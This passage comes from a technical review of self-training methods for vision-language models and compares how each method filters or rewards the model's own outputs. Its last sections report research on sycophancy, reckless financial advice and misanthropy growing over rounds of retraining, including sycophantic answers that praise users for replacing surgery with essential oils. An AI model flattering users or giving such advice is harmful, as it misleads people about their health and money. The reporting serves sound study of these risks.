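STaR's hint can't repair a misread chart, because knowing that the difference is 14 does not reveal the height of either bar. Pan and colleagues try to correct the reading itself. Their starting point is that models describe details more accurately when they compare two similar pictures with nearly the same question. Their method, VC-STaR, has three steps:

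1. The model receives the picture, the question and the correct answer, and drafts a reasoning text.
2. It compares the picture with a similar one. If the two answers differ, it describes what is different, and otherwise what the pictures have in common.
3. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger text model, rewrites the draft. Its instructions say that the comparison is more reliable than the draft.

The team found about 240,000 suitable pairs in 21 collections of visual questions. They kept the 86,000 in which the model failed on its own but succeeded when given the comparison and the correct answer as a hint. A final check for faulty patterns in the text reduced these to 55,000. The model went through only one round, so the experiment cannot show whether errors grow or gains level off over more rounds.

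VC-STaR raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on six benchmarks from 55.5 to 58.1. With STaR, it was 55.4. Two of the benchmarks test for visual hallucination. On MMVP, VC-STaR scored 75.7, compared with 73.0 for STaR and 70.0 for the base model. On HallusionBench, the scores were 56.3, 55.9 and 53.1, in the same order. Both benchmarks test vision through the answers to questions that require a close look at the image, and neither counts false statements in the reasoning.

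VC-STaR's largest lead over STaR was on the mathematical problems of MathVision, where it scored 25.3 compared with 19.8. This is surprising for a method meant to correct what the model sees. Some of the advantage may come from Qwen2.5-72B writing clearer reasoning than the 7-billion-parameter model could alone. Having the large model rewrite the drafts without any comparison would help to settle this, but the published tests do not include such a run.

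Another of their experiments does suggest that the comparison matters. On GQA, a set of questions about everyday pictures, the base model scored 45.4%. It scored 50.6% after training with pairs that had the same answer, and 53.7% after training with pairs that had different answers. Qwen2.5-72B rewrote the drafts in both cases, so its skill alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Why hard questions fade

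Answer matching also changes which questions the model trains on. Suppose a training set has 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard questions, all with numerical answers, so guesses are rarely right. The model writes ten responses to each question.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a text passes | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| Expected number of passing texts | 900 | 500 | 50 |
| Share of the training data | 62.1% | 34.5% | 3.4% |

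Hard questions make up a third of the set but only 3.4% of the data, and about 60 of them contribute nothing. If the pass rates then rise to 95% for the easy questions and 70% for the medium ones, the hard questions' share falls to 2.9%, even though the model is no worse at them. Keeping at most one text per question would raise their share in the first round to about 17%, but it would not add any of the roughly 60 missing questions.

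Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, measured this effect in four text models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the models' own training texts covered fewer of the hardest problems than the original data, and the texts were shorter and more predictable. On school mathematics, the largest gains came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. With only one or two samples per question, three of the four models ended up worse than after ordinary fine-tuning on human solutions.

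To test whether the missing questions were responsible, the team added a human solution for every question without a passing text. Accuracy improved for all models and sample sizes. That supports their explanation, although human solutions may also help because they are better written.

Trying more often takes a lot of computation, since a question with a pass rate of 1% needs 100 attempts on average for one success. Ding and colleagues instead helped the models with every question on which fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three datasets used for training. The figures for texts and questions are for Llama2-7B.

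| Training data | Texts generated | Questions with a passing text | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | – | – | 21.00 | 37.27 |
| Eight attempts per question | 0.24 million | 52.6% | 21.53 | 36.87 |
| Up to 128 attempts on hard questions | 1.67 million | 80.7% | 23.84 | 37.55 |
| Hint: correct answer | 0.37 million | 99.0% | 23.44 | 38.71 |
| Hint: full human solution | 0.34 million | 99.9% | 24.32 | 39.14 |
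| Hint: a stronger model's feedback on the failed attempt | 0.36 million | 96.3% | 25.00 | 39.34 |
| Hint: first steps of a human solution | 0.38 million | 82.0% | 25.91 | 41.64 |

The best method for both models was to reveal the first steps of a human solution and add more after each failure. It produced texts with the right answer for far fewer questions than revealing the full solution did, so the number of questions covered does not alone explain the gains. When the prompt contained the full solution, the models tended to skip steps. A text with skipped steps ends in the right answer but lacks the reasoning needed to get there, much like a lucky guess. Partial solutions would also be hard to provide for visual questions, because most datasets contain only answers.

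VC-STaR deals with the imbalance by leaving out easy questions. When Pan and colleagues put 20,000 of them back, the HallusionBench score fell from 56.3 to 52.2 and the MathVision score from 25.3 to 23.3. After they added another 20,000, MathVision fell further to 21.9, but HallusionBench recovered to 55.7. The method still loses the hardest questions, because it drops those the model can't solve even with the comparison and the hint.

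### Rescuing failed texts and checking attention

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Learn to Think*. They used two sets of closed medical questions, SLAKE and VQA-Rad, and geometry problems that require a number or expression rather than a multiple-choice answer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B attempted each question ten times and got every attempt wrong on more than 40% of the geometry problems.

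The VISTA method first tries to repair failed texts. Errors often occur late, so the beginning may be worth keeping. VISTA puts the picture after the question and runs the failed text through the model again. It finds the first token that is no longer among the model's five most probable choices, replaces it with the most probable one and deletes everything after it. The model then completes the text three times. This produced a correct answer for 37% of the geometry problems that previously had none, and raised the average number of passing texts per problem from 2.4 to 4.4.

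The success rate on the medical questions was above 80%, but this is less impressive than it sounds. If a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly ten times and each failed text gets three new endings, the model has thirty more attempts, and only one has to reach the right answer. An ending that gets there by chance passes as easily as one based on a better look at the scan.

The second part of VISTA is meant to remove texts that neglect the picture. As a model writes, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention. From a middle layer of the network, the software adds up the attention to the picture ($\lambda_{\text{vis}}$), the question ($\lambda_{\text{ins}}$) and the general instructions ($\lambda_{\text{sys}}$), and calculates

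$$S = \frac{\lambda_{\text{vis}}}{\lambda_{\text{sys}} + \lambda_{\text{vis}} + \lambda_{\text{ins}}}.$$

It removes a text if this value is more than half a standard deviation below the average of the other passing texts for the same question. If all the texts make equally little use of the picture, most of them will therefore stay.

To test the score, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4o look for invented details and contradictions in texts about VQA-Rad. The 586 texts in which it found some had an average standardised score of −0.20, compared with 0.31 for 586 other texts. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, VISTA's threshold keeps about 62% of the faulty texts and 79% of the others. By the filter arithmetic used earlier, filtering then multiplies the odds that a text is sound by only about 1.3. The score is still useful, since training on the texts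 with the lowest scores gave much worse results than training on those with the highest.

Zhong and colleagues ran three rounds with two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, restarting from the base model each round. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on the three datasets.

| Method | 3B model, rounds 1 to 3 | 7B model, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 57.35, 58.06, 60.13 | 62.92, 63.35, 63.68 |
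| ReST-EM | 58.58, 60.71, 62.56 | 63.97, 66.35, 66.25 |
| R3V | 57.89, 63.18, 61.17 | 64.85, 66.74, 66.76 |
| VISTA | 62.41, 63.39, 65.87 | 66.44, 67.12, 68.87 |

The models scored 52.21% and 62.20% before these rounds, after fine-tuning on a first small set of their own answers. VISTA was ahead in every round and still improving when the experiment ended. With the larger model, ReST-EM and R3V levelled off after the second round. Repeated rounds also mattered less there than in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. A single pass with thirty samples per question reached 66.00%, almost the same as three rounds of ReST-EM.

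Small changes between rounds may be noise, because the test sets are small and the results have no error bars. In the third round of R3V, the smaller model answered 12 fewer of the 251 VQA-Rad questions correctly. Zhong and colleagues describe some of the declines, especially in geometry, as model collapse. But with STaR, the smaller model's geometry score fell only from 32.1% to 30.8%, a difference of eight questions out of 601.

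The losses outside the training subject are more worrying. After one round on SLAKE, ReST-EM lowered the smaller model's score on the medical part of MMMU from 16.3% to 14.0%, while VISTA raised it to 17.6%. After one round on geometry, ReST-EM lowered scores on MathVerse, another test of mathematics with diagrams, from 17.1% to 15.5% and R3V lowered them to 12.3%, while VISTA raised them to 21.8%. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen-VL on R3V's texts from all their tasks together, its MMMU score rose from 30.4% to 35.6%. These experiments used different models and training, but a broad mix of questions probably protects against some of this loss.

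Zhong and colleagues also tested the models with questions about optical illusions. After training on VQA-Rad, ReST-EM did well on ordinary pictures but poorly on illusions, while VISTA did best in all five categories. This suggests that VISTA's models rely more on what is in the picture. As in VC-STaR's hallucination tests, however, a model can score well and still misread the picture in its reasoning. None of the three teams appears to have counted such errors after every round, although checking 100 texts per task, as Cheng and colleagues did, would have been enough to show a large increase.

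## Filtering without labels: the model's own agreement as the test

Checking the model's final answer requires knowing the correct one, and most pictures on the web have no label. A developer can still test whether the model's answers agree with each other. This requires only computation and works on any picture, but agreement is evidence that an answer is correct only if the model's mistakes vary more than its correct answers do.

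### What a vote removes

Majority voting uses the model's most common answer as the training label. Suppose a developer has 100 photographs of blue birds, and the model's answers for each photograph are always one of two species. The model answers 11 times per photograph. If at least nine answers agree, the developer keeps the photograph and labels it with that species.

| Photographs | Chance that one answer is right | Wrong names with one answer each | Wrong names that pass the vote |
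|---|---|---|---|
| 60 that the model recognises | 90% | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| 20 on which it guesses | 50% | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| 20 that it takes for the other species | 10% | 18.0 | 18.2 |

The vote keeps 74 photographs and raises the share named correctly from 66% to 75%. It removes nearly all the random mistakes but none of the consistent ones. A stricter rule doesn't help, because the model is as consistent about the birds it mistakes for others as about those it recognises. Requiring all 11 answers to agree leaves only 25 photographs, with a quarter of them still misnamed.

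Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, measured how much voting helps BAGEL-7B. Taking the majority of 32 answers, without any training, improved its results on 17 benchmarks by an average of 0.41%. On questions about pictures, accuracy rose only from 64.6% to 64.7%. Most of BAGEL's mistakes were probably consistent, since voting over so many answers should have removed a lot of random ones. Training on majority answers with TTRL gave a gain of 0.59%, and two variants that reward agreement in a more graded way reached 1.82% and 2.07%. Several of the benchmarks ask for captions, where voting makes little sense because two correct captions rarely match word for word.

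### Rebuilding the question and the answer

Free text needs a looser test of agreement. In *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose that if the image, question or answer in a good training example is hidden, the model should be able to rebuild it from the other two. In practice, their method hides only the question or the answer, never the image.

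1. LLaVA-1.5 trains again on its original 665,000 examples, rearranged so that it learns to write a question, an answer or both.
2. The model writes a question $Q$ and an answer $A$ for each of a million unlabelled web images.
3. From the image and $Q$, it writes a new answer $A'$. From the image and $A$, it writes a new question $Q'$.
4. Software scores the example by how similar the rebuilt parts are to the originals:

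$$S = \sqrt{\text{Sim}(Q,Q') \times \text{Sim}(A,A')}.$$

5. The developer keeps the best-scoring 20% of each type of example, adds them to the original data and fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5 on the whole set.

Because the formula multiplies the similarities, a well-rebuilt question can't make up for a contradictory answer. Similarities of 1.0 and 0.1 give a score of 0.32, whereas their average is 0.55. In one published example that the filter rejected, the scene is indoors in the original answer and outdoors in the rebuilt one.

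In one example that passed, the answer reads "The painting displayed in the image is a blue picture". If the painting were green and the model saw it as blue every time, the answer would still match. The rebuilt question would match too, because the answer already contains most of it. Rebuilding the question therefore tests the text more than the reading of the image, and it favours answers that repeat the question.

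GPT-4o judged 85.3% of the examples that passed the filter to be accurate, compared with 59.9% of those that failed. Human volunteers judged 89% and 83% to be accurate, a much smaller difference. They rated only 100 examples, so this difference could be due to chance. By their judgment, most of the examples the filter rejects are accurate, and about one in nine of those it passes is inaccurate.

The table shows the results for the LLaVA-1.5 model with 7 billion parameters.

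| Training data | GQA | ScienceQA | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 62.00 | 66.80 | 30.5 | 63.4 |
| With all new examples | 62.87 | 67.48 | 30.7 | 63.7 |
| With the lowest-scoring 20% | 62.85 | 66.70 | 30.4 | 64.4 |
| With the highest-scoring 20% (round 1) | 63.35 | 67.72 | 33.1 | 66.9 |
| After round 2, with further images | 63.25 | 67.77 | 33.9 | 67.7 |

The fairest test of the filter compares training on the highest- and lowest-scoring fifths of the examples, which are equally large. The highest-scoring fifth gives better results on all four benchmarks, but on GQA about two-thirds of the gain also appears without any filtering. The filter's advantage is largest on MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, which are small and use a language model to grade free text. Scores on these two are also unstable. When Deng and colleagues kept the best half of the examples instead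 of the best fifth, both scores fell slightly below the original model's.

The second round added little. Deng and colleagues suspect that unlabelled images contain limited usable information and that the first round had used most of it. Another possibility is that the filter had already removed most of the random errors and couldn't remove the rest. Two rounds are too few to tell which explanation is right. The first round also worked on other models, improving the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on all eight benchmarks and Qwen2.5-VL-3B on five of six.

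The team also gives a theoretical reason why unlabelled images should help. If a picture is a fixed function of its text plus independent noise, more pictures allow a better estimate of the noise, and so of which text fits which picture. They acknowledge that these assumptions can't be directly verified for modern models. The argument also doesn't cover training on incorrect text written by the model, which is the step that matters most here.

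### Agreement without looking

A model may also agree with itself because it hardly uses the picture, as in the earlier skateboard example. Venkatraman and colleagues call this *visual under-conditioning*. The vision encoder registers the scene correctly, but the part that writes the text relies on which things usually appear together. Chen and colleagues' survey treats this as a case of the self-confirming loop, in which the answers and the reward come from the same weights and so share the same biases.

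To test this, Venkatraman and colleagues compared several self-improving methods on 18 benchmarks, using Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. One method was *EvoLMM*, which rewards agreement on questions that the model writes itself. Several members of the team had developed *EvoLMM*, so they were partly criticising their own earlier work. The table shows how much *EvoLMM* training changed the scores.

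| Benchmark | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | +3.59 | +0.95 | +1.08 | +0.30 |
| OK-VQA (pictures and general knowledge) | −2.73 | −1.14 | +0.34 | +0.32 |
| POPE (is this object in the picture?) | −1.42 | −0.20 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | −0.70 | +3.18 | +0.83 | +0.56 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | −0.94 | −2.94 | −0.28 | −0.24 |

In the smallest model, science questions improve while tasks that depend on the details of a photograph get worse, as the hypothesis predicts. In the larger models, most of the losses shrink or turn into gains. Captioning gets worse at every model size only on Flickr30k, although the paper makes this claim about captioning in general. Some of the losses may be noise. Across three runs of the 8-billion-parameter model with different random seeds, the COCO score had a standard deviation of about 0.7, as large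 as the drop in the smallest model.

The type of training image is another possible cause. *EvoLMM* trained on mathematical and scientific images, from which a model learns little about describing a street or a meadow. Vision-Zero, a self-play method, improved all four caption scores at every size when trained on real-world pictures. Venkatraman and colleagues argue that a mismatch of images can't explain everything, but they don't report a run that rewards agreement on everyday photographs, which would separate the two explanations.

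They published attention measurements only for the original models and those trained with their own remedy, not for *EvoLMM* or the other methods. The idea that training for agreement makes a model attend less to the image is therefore an inference from benchmark scores. The survey by Chen and colleagues overstates the evidence by presenting this idea as a finding of the study. The survey also describes a similar problem in self-distillation, where a copy of the model that has seen a reference text teaches the ordinary copy. The teaching copy can rely on the text and ignore the image, and the ordinary copy then learns language habits instead of how to interpret images.

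### Rewarding answers that change with the picture

The remedy is VISE (Visual Invariance Self-Evolution). Half of its reward comes from the blurring test described earlier, which the model passes only if it stops reporting an object once that object is blurred. The other half comes from a location test, in which the model names an object and draws a box around it. Software then flips, crops or slightly rotates the picture, and the model draws the box again. The software can calculate where the new box should be from the exact change it made to the picture.

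If $B_1$ is the calculated box, $B_2$ the one the model draws and $C$ the smallest box around both, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{|B_1 \cap B_2|}{|B_1 \cup B_2|} - \frac{|C| - |B_1 \cup B_2|}{|C|}\right),$$

where the bars denote areas. A perfect match earns 1. If the model's box is shifted sideways by half its width, the overlap is a third of the combined area and $C$ has no empty space, so the reward is 0.67. Distant boxes earn close to 0.

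Training used 4,000 unlabelled COCO photographs in one continuous run of 4,000 steps, so there are no separate rounds to compare. The smallest model's caption score on COCO rose from 21.54 to 38.39, and the share of objects in its captions that were absent from the photograph fell from 13.2% to 8.2%. The blurring test alone raised the caption score by 14.0 points, compared with 4.8 for the location test alone. The score stayed at 21.4 when rewards were random, so additional training on photographs does not explain the gain. Training on a different photo collection worked just as well in the 8-billion-parameter model.

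The models also paid more attention to the image while writing. Averaged over 100 photographs, the increase was 2.84% in the smallest model and 2.56% in the next larger one. The experiments don't support the paper's conclusion that directly increasing this attention is "both necessary and sufficient" for broad gains, because none of them tested the effect of raising attention alone. VISE rewards boxes and yes-or-no answers, and attention rose as a by-product.

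The size of the caption gain also needs an explanation, because VISE reinforces no text other than box coordinates. METEOR, a second measure of overlap with human captions, rose by only 1.1 points, so some of the jump may come from a change in style or length that brought the captions closer to the short COCO references. The random-reward run can't rule this out, since random rewards don't push the style in any particular direction. But the captions still mentioned 72% of the objects in the pictures, so the model did not reduce its false claims simply by naming fewer objects.

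VISE's advantage over other methods shrinks in larger models. With 8 billion parameters, VISE scored 38.49 on COCO, against 37.42 for Vision-Zero trained on real-world pictures, even though those pictures had been prepared with GPT-4o. VISE's reduction in false objects shrank to 0.4 percentage points. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that larger models already make good use of the image before this training begins.

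VISE can catch an answer that doesn't depend on the picture, but it misses one that depends on the picture in a consistently wrong way. A model that labels every blue grosbeak an indigo bunting would still earn the full reward, because it would draw the same box around the bird before and after a flip, and report "the indigo bunting" as visible in the intact photograph and gone from the blurred one. Neither test penalises oversized boxes. A box around the whole photograph stays in place when the picture is flipped, and blurring its contents hides the bird. Only the penalty for diverging from the starting model discourages oversized boxes.

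### Worse answers on purpose, and a score for each sentence

Two methods from 2024 had already tried to make the training signal depend on the picture. One of them, STIC (Self-Training on Image Comprehension) by Yihe Deng and colleagues, uses preference optimisation without judging any individual answer. The model describes an unlabelled picture in response to a careful prompt, and this description becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is what the model writes when given a corrupted version of the picture or a prompt that invites it to invent things.

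STIC thus teaches the model to avoid the kinds of mistakes that bad pictures and bad prompts provoke. It can't catch a mistake in the preferred description, because nothing checks that description. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER, a benchmark for invented content. After STIC, the model's descriptions covered 52.1% of the objects in the pictures, up from 49.6%, but 35.8% of the descriptions contained something invented, up from 31.2%.

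Calibrated Self-Rewarding, published the same year by Zhou and colleagues, scores each sentence as the model writes it, combining the probability the model gives the sentence with CLIP's measure of how well the sentence fits the picture. The model then trains to prefer its best-scored answers to its worst-scored ones, and the process repeats. The CLIP score can catch a sentence that mentions a clock when the room has none. It helps less with small details, numbers and the relations between objects, and ten rounds of captioning have already shown that it can rise while the sentences get worse. The model's own probability is again a form of self-agreement, since it favours whatever the model was already inclined to write.

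### Three rounds of online self-calibration

Chen, Yang and colleagues propose a method called OSCAR, which relies on the observation that models are better at checking than at writing. When LLaVA-1.5 described 500 COCO photographs, 49% of its captions mentioned at least one absent object. The team then asked the model about each of these objects separately, as in "Is there a clock in the image?", and deleted those it said were absent. After this, 36% of the captions still mentioned an absent object. The test was favourable to the model because the team asked only about objects already known to be absent. A model checking itself would have to ask about every object and would sometimes deny real ones.

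OSCAR builds each description sentence by sentence as a tree of alternatives. For every sentence, the model gives the probability that the sentence mentions only what is in the picture. OSCAR also completes the description and checks the objects it names against the dataset's object labels. If they are all correct, the model grades the description's logic, fluency and redundancy from 0 to 10, and OSCAR adds a tenth of that grade to the probability. If any object is wrong, it adds nothing. A sentence with a probability of 0.8 in a description graded 7 therefore scores 1.5, or 0.8 if the description names an absent object. OSCAR passes these scores back up the tree, so an early sentence loses value if it tends to lead to mistakes later. The best and worst branches become pairs for DPO.

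Despite its name, the method therefore depends on human labels. With these labels, it can detect any absent object in COCO's 80 categories, but not a wrong colour, a wrong count or an absent object outside those categories. The only check for these errors is the model's own verdict, and the prompt for that verdict covers absent objects but not colours or counts.

| LLaVA-1.5 | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
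|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B: captions with an absent object, % | 49.0 | 32.0 | 28.6 | 27.6 |
| 7B: objects covered on AMBER, % | 49.6 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 45.7 |
| 7B: MM-Vet | 32.5 | 32.9 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| 13B: captions with an absent object, % | 44.8 | 16.4 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| 13B: objects covered on AMBER, % | 50.9 | 45.8 | 48.7 | 47.6 |
| 13B: MM-Vet | 37.6 | 37.4 | 35.6 | 36.5 |

Both models named fewer objects that weren't in the image with every round, and the drop was steep in the larger model. They also named fewer of the objects that were there, which makes mistakes easier to avoid. General ability, as measured by MM-Vet, improved in the smaller model and fell slightly in the larger one. DPO compares each new model with the one from the previous round rather than the original, so it limits how far the model can move in one round, but the model can still drift far from the original over many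 rounds.

The labels account for much of the success. In a one-round test on the smaller model, the tree search with only the model's verdict on each sentence lowered the share of faulty captions from 49.0% to 45.6%. The share fell to 44.0% with only the labels and the grade, and to 32.0% with everything together. The model's own checking therefore helps mainly when combined with a signal the model can't influence.

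The OSCAR experiments also give a reason to train a model on its own descriptions. When LLaVA-1.5 trained on 10,000 descriptions by Qwen3-VL, a much better model, the share of its AMBER descriptions with invented content doubled from 31.2% to 62.7%. When it trained on its own unfiltered descriptions, the share was 30.6%. Chen and colleagues explain that the weaker model learns to guess because it is trained to describe details it can't see. Length probably played a part too. Invented objects rose only from 7.6% to 9.2% of all objects mentioned, so the model may have written longer descriptions, with more chances to make a mistake.

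### Choosing the answer before the picture exists

SIMIT sets the answer before making the picture, so it doesn't need to judge whether the answer is right. For each unlabelled test question, the model, BAGEL, writes similar questions and their answers, then produces pictures to match. It draws natural scenes itself, but for charts and diagrams it writes a short specification that ordinary software draws. If BAGEL specifies a chart with 34 ice creams on Monday and 48 on Tuesday, a difference of 14 is correct even if BAGEL reads charts badly.

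The guarantee is weaker for natural scenes because the same model draws the picture, checks it against the description and later learns from it. If BAGEL draws a bunting when asked for a grosbeak, and also mistakes buntings for grosbeaks, the check will pass a wrong example. A further filter removes examples when the model gives the intended answer too high or too low a probability. This can remove faulty pictures, but it can also remove correct examples that the model gets badly wrong, which are the most useful for training.

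SIMIT generates its examples only once, so its results compare different ways of using those examples rather than successive rounds. The figures are average gains over the untrained model across the 17 benchmarks.

| Use of the invented examples | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Shown in the prompt, no training | 6.98% |
| Training separately for each question | 1.69% |
| Training on the examples for the whole test set | 6.39% |
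| Training on the whole set, then showing them in the prompt | 7.20% |

All but one of these gains are well above the 0.59% to 2.07% from training on agreement. But the examples work about as well in the prompt as in training, so they may mostly show the model how long an answer should be and what form it should take. The largest gains were on captions and short questions about pictures, where form matters a lot. On documents and charts, the best version of SIMIT scored 79.7 and the best agreement method scored 79.6.

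### Rewards that the model gives itself

None of these methods trains a reward model, but some come close to using one. Majority voting and Triangular Consistency apply fixed rules to the model's answers, and STIC sets in advance which answer counts as better. VISE also uses a fixed rule, although half of its reward depends on the model's reported observations. Calibrated Self-Rewarding and OSCAR go further by making the model's own probabilities or grades part of the reward, so the model acts partly as a reward model without having been trained as one. SIMIT uses the model's verdict to select examples but not to reward answers.

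Self-assigned rewards seem to achieve little by themselves. When Kaya and colleagues had BAGEL judge its own answers and trained it on the verdicts, it gained 0.87%, and this took 251 times as much computing time as answering the questions. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a related experiment in which text models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information or changes to their weights. The amount of new information per revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round was enough to make it rise again.

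## Whether behavioural traits grow when a model is retrained on its outputs

Self-training could also change how a model treats its users. A model that flatters people slightly might flatter them more after each round of training on its own answers. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this with text models in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. In most of their experiments, the trait stayed about as strong or faded. The main exception was preference optimisation that continued from the previous round's weights.

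### Seven traits and a threshold

Each experiment began by training a model to have one trait, using a small set of examples generated by another language model. This seed model, $M_{\text{seed}}$, generated the training data for the next model, and each later model did the same. The seven traits were sycophancy, misalignment (here, reckless financial advice), misanthropy, hopelessness, a superstitious optimism called "lucky", a mystical and effusive tone called "bliss", and pessimism about the shares of the chip maker NVIDIA.

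After each round, the model answered twelve questions that gave the trait an opening without asking for it. For sycophancy, one question came from a user who had stopped taking medication because they felt fine. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait and, separately, for coherence. If $s(M_j)$ is the trait score after round $j$, a run counts as amplification when

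$$\max_{j \ge 4}\,\big[s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}})\big] \ge 15.$$

Roe and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 points to stay above the noise in the judge's scores. A single high score in the fourth round or later is enough to meet it, so a brief spike counts. A seed model that already scores above 85 can't qualify, however extreme it becomes.

| Set-up | Training data in each round | Starting weights in each round | Models |
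|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | The previous model's answers to requests for everyday advice | Original model | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.3-70B |
| Document training | Texts the previous model wrote from a neutral opening | Original model | Four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | Pairs in which the previous model's answer is preferred to the original model's | Previous round's model | Qwen3-4B |

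Document training simulates how AI-written text enters the web data used for future models. The DPO set-up simulates a company that keeps updating a model for users who prefer its latest version. No filter removed any answers, and each round's data replaced the previous round's.

### Growth that two extra examples can undo

In ordinary fine-tuning, the outcome depended heavily on the amount of data. The "lucky" trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it faded almost to zero by the sixth round. Larger datasets preserved traits better but did not strengthen them. With enough data, "bliss" stayed at about the same level for at least 20 rounds.

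Document training amplified a trait in 12 of 270 trials (4.4%). Five involved "bliss", five involved pessimism about NVIDIA, and two involved misalignment. In the largest model, "bliss" and misalignment grew when each round had 30 documents, but not when it had 50.

When a trait grew, the answers usually became less coherent. The "lucky" model reached nearly the maximum score while its answers turned into strings of emojis, and the hopeless Llama model repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues call this trade-off a natural shield, because a model that has stopped making sense is unlikely to persuade anyone. But their sycophancy results show that this protection is incomplete. In the runs where sycophancy grew, the answers became formulaic but stayed fluent, and they praised users for replacing surgery with essential oils. Such answers would be more dangerous than strings of emojis and harder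 to notice.

### The same runs with new random seeds

To test whether the growth was repeatable, the team reran cases of amplification from ordinary fine-tuning with new random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. In half of the 340 reruns, they kept the seed model and repeated only the later rounds, and in the other half they also retrained the seed model.

| Trait | Amplified again, same seed model | Amplified again, new seed model |
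|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continuing from the previous weights | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 successes in the middle column, so a trait can grow fairly dependably once a suitable seed model exists. The reruns in the right-hand column are weaker evidence against amplification than they look. Going from 14 to 16 seed examples raised the hopelessness score from about 5 to about 40, and two more examples raised it past 80. Roe and colleagues explain that, because the score rises so steeply, a retrained seed model often didn't acquire the trait at all, which left nothing to amplify. The reruns therefore show that the trait is hard to implant with so few examples,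 but they show much less about what happens once it is established.

### Why preference optimisation is different

Under DPO with continued weights, the "lucky" trait grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per round. "Bliss" grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly grew. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth round.

A simplified calculation shows why ordinary fine-tuning and DPO affect traits differently. Suppose a model shows a trait with probability $p$, and training adjusts only the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If a share $a$ of the training answers show the trait, fine-tuning changes the log-odds in proportion to $a - p$, so the change falls to zero once the model shows the trait as often as its training data do. In DPO, let $a$ be the share among the preferred answers and $b$ the share among the rejected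 ones. At the start of a round, the change is proportional to $a - b$ whatever the value of $p$, so DPO initially strengthens the trait whenever it is more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.

For example, suppose the original model shows a trait in 10% of its answers and the seed model shows it in 15%. Each round multiplies the difference between the previous model's share and the original's 10% by five, then adds the result to the trait's log-odds. The only choice is whether to add it to the previous model's log-odds or the original model's.

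| Share of answers with the trait, % | Seed model | Next five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing from the previous weights | 15 | 18, 26, 43, 80, 99 |
| Restarting from the original weights | 15 | 12, 11, 11, 10, 10 |

The experiments with restarts mostly agree with the calculation. When Roe and colleagues restarted DPO from the original model in every round, "lucky" and misanthropy did not grow, except when a constant learning rate was combined with a large dataset. Even then, the scores stopped rising after the second round. The calculation also allows traits to grow despite restarts, if each round's push is more than about twice as strong.

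Traits grew reliably only when training both continued from the previous weights and favoured the newer model's answers. Document training without restarts produced no clear growth in Qwen3-4B, and hopelessness grew slightly less often when ordinary fine-tuning continued from the previous weights than when it restarted. Limiting how many rounds of DPO build on each other, as Roe and colleagues recommend, therefore seems a sensible precaution.

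### Political bias in GPT-2

Earlier research had found that such traits can grow in ordinary fine-tuning too. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. In each round, the model rewrote the articles by continuing them 64 tokens at a time, and the next model was trained on the result. A separate classifier labelled 53.7% of the articles written by the first model, which was trained on the real ones, as right-leaning. The share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round and then levelled off.

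That is a rise of 13.9 percentage points. A share of articles and a judge's score are different measures, but an equal rise on a 100-point scale would fall just short of Roe and colleagues' threshold. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. GPT-2's text also deteriorated and was largely incoherent by the tenth round, which fits the trade-off between growth and coherence.

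Some of the increase may have occurred because GPT-2 generated its text by always choosing the most probable next token. If a model gives a right-leaning phrase a probability of 54% and a neutral one 46%, random sampling roughly reproduces that split, but this method produces the right-leaning phrase every time. The next model is then trained on text that is more one-sided than the previous model's probabilities. In the published version of the study, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) also report simulations in which bias grows without any sampling error.

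Real articles countered the political bias only when they were balanced. Adding 10% of the original articles in each round brought the right-leaning share down to 41.9% after ten rounds, and accumulating all the data brought it to 42.7%. In another experiment, the first model trained only on centrist articles, and the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% in ten rounds. Retaining real articles, which were also centrist, kept the text readable but did not stop this increase.

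### Models that overrate their own work

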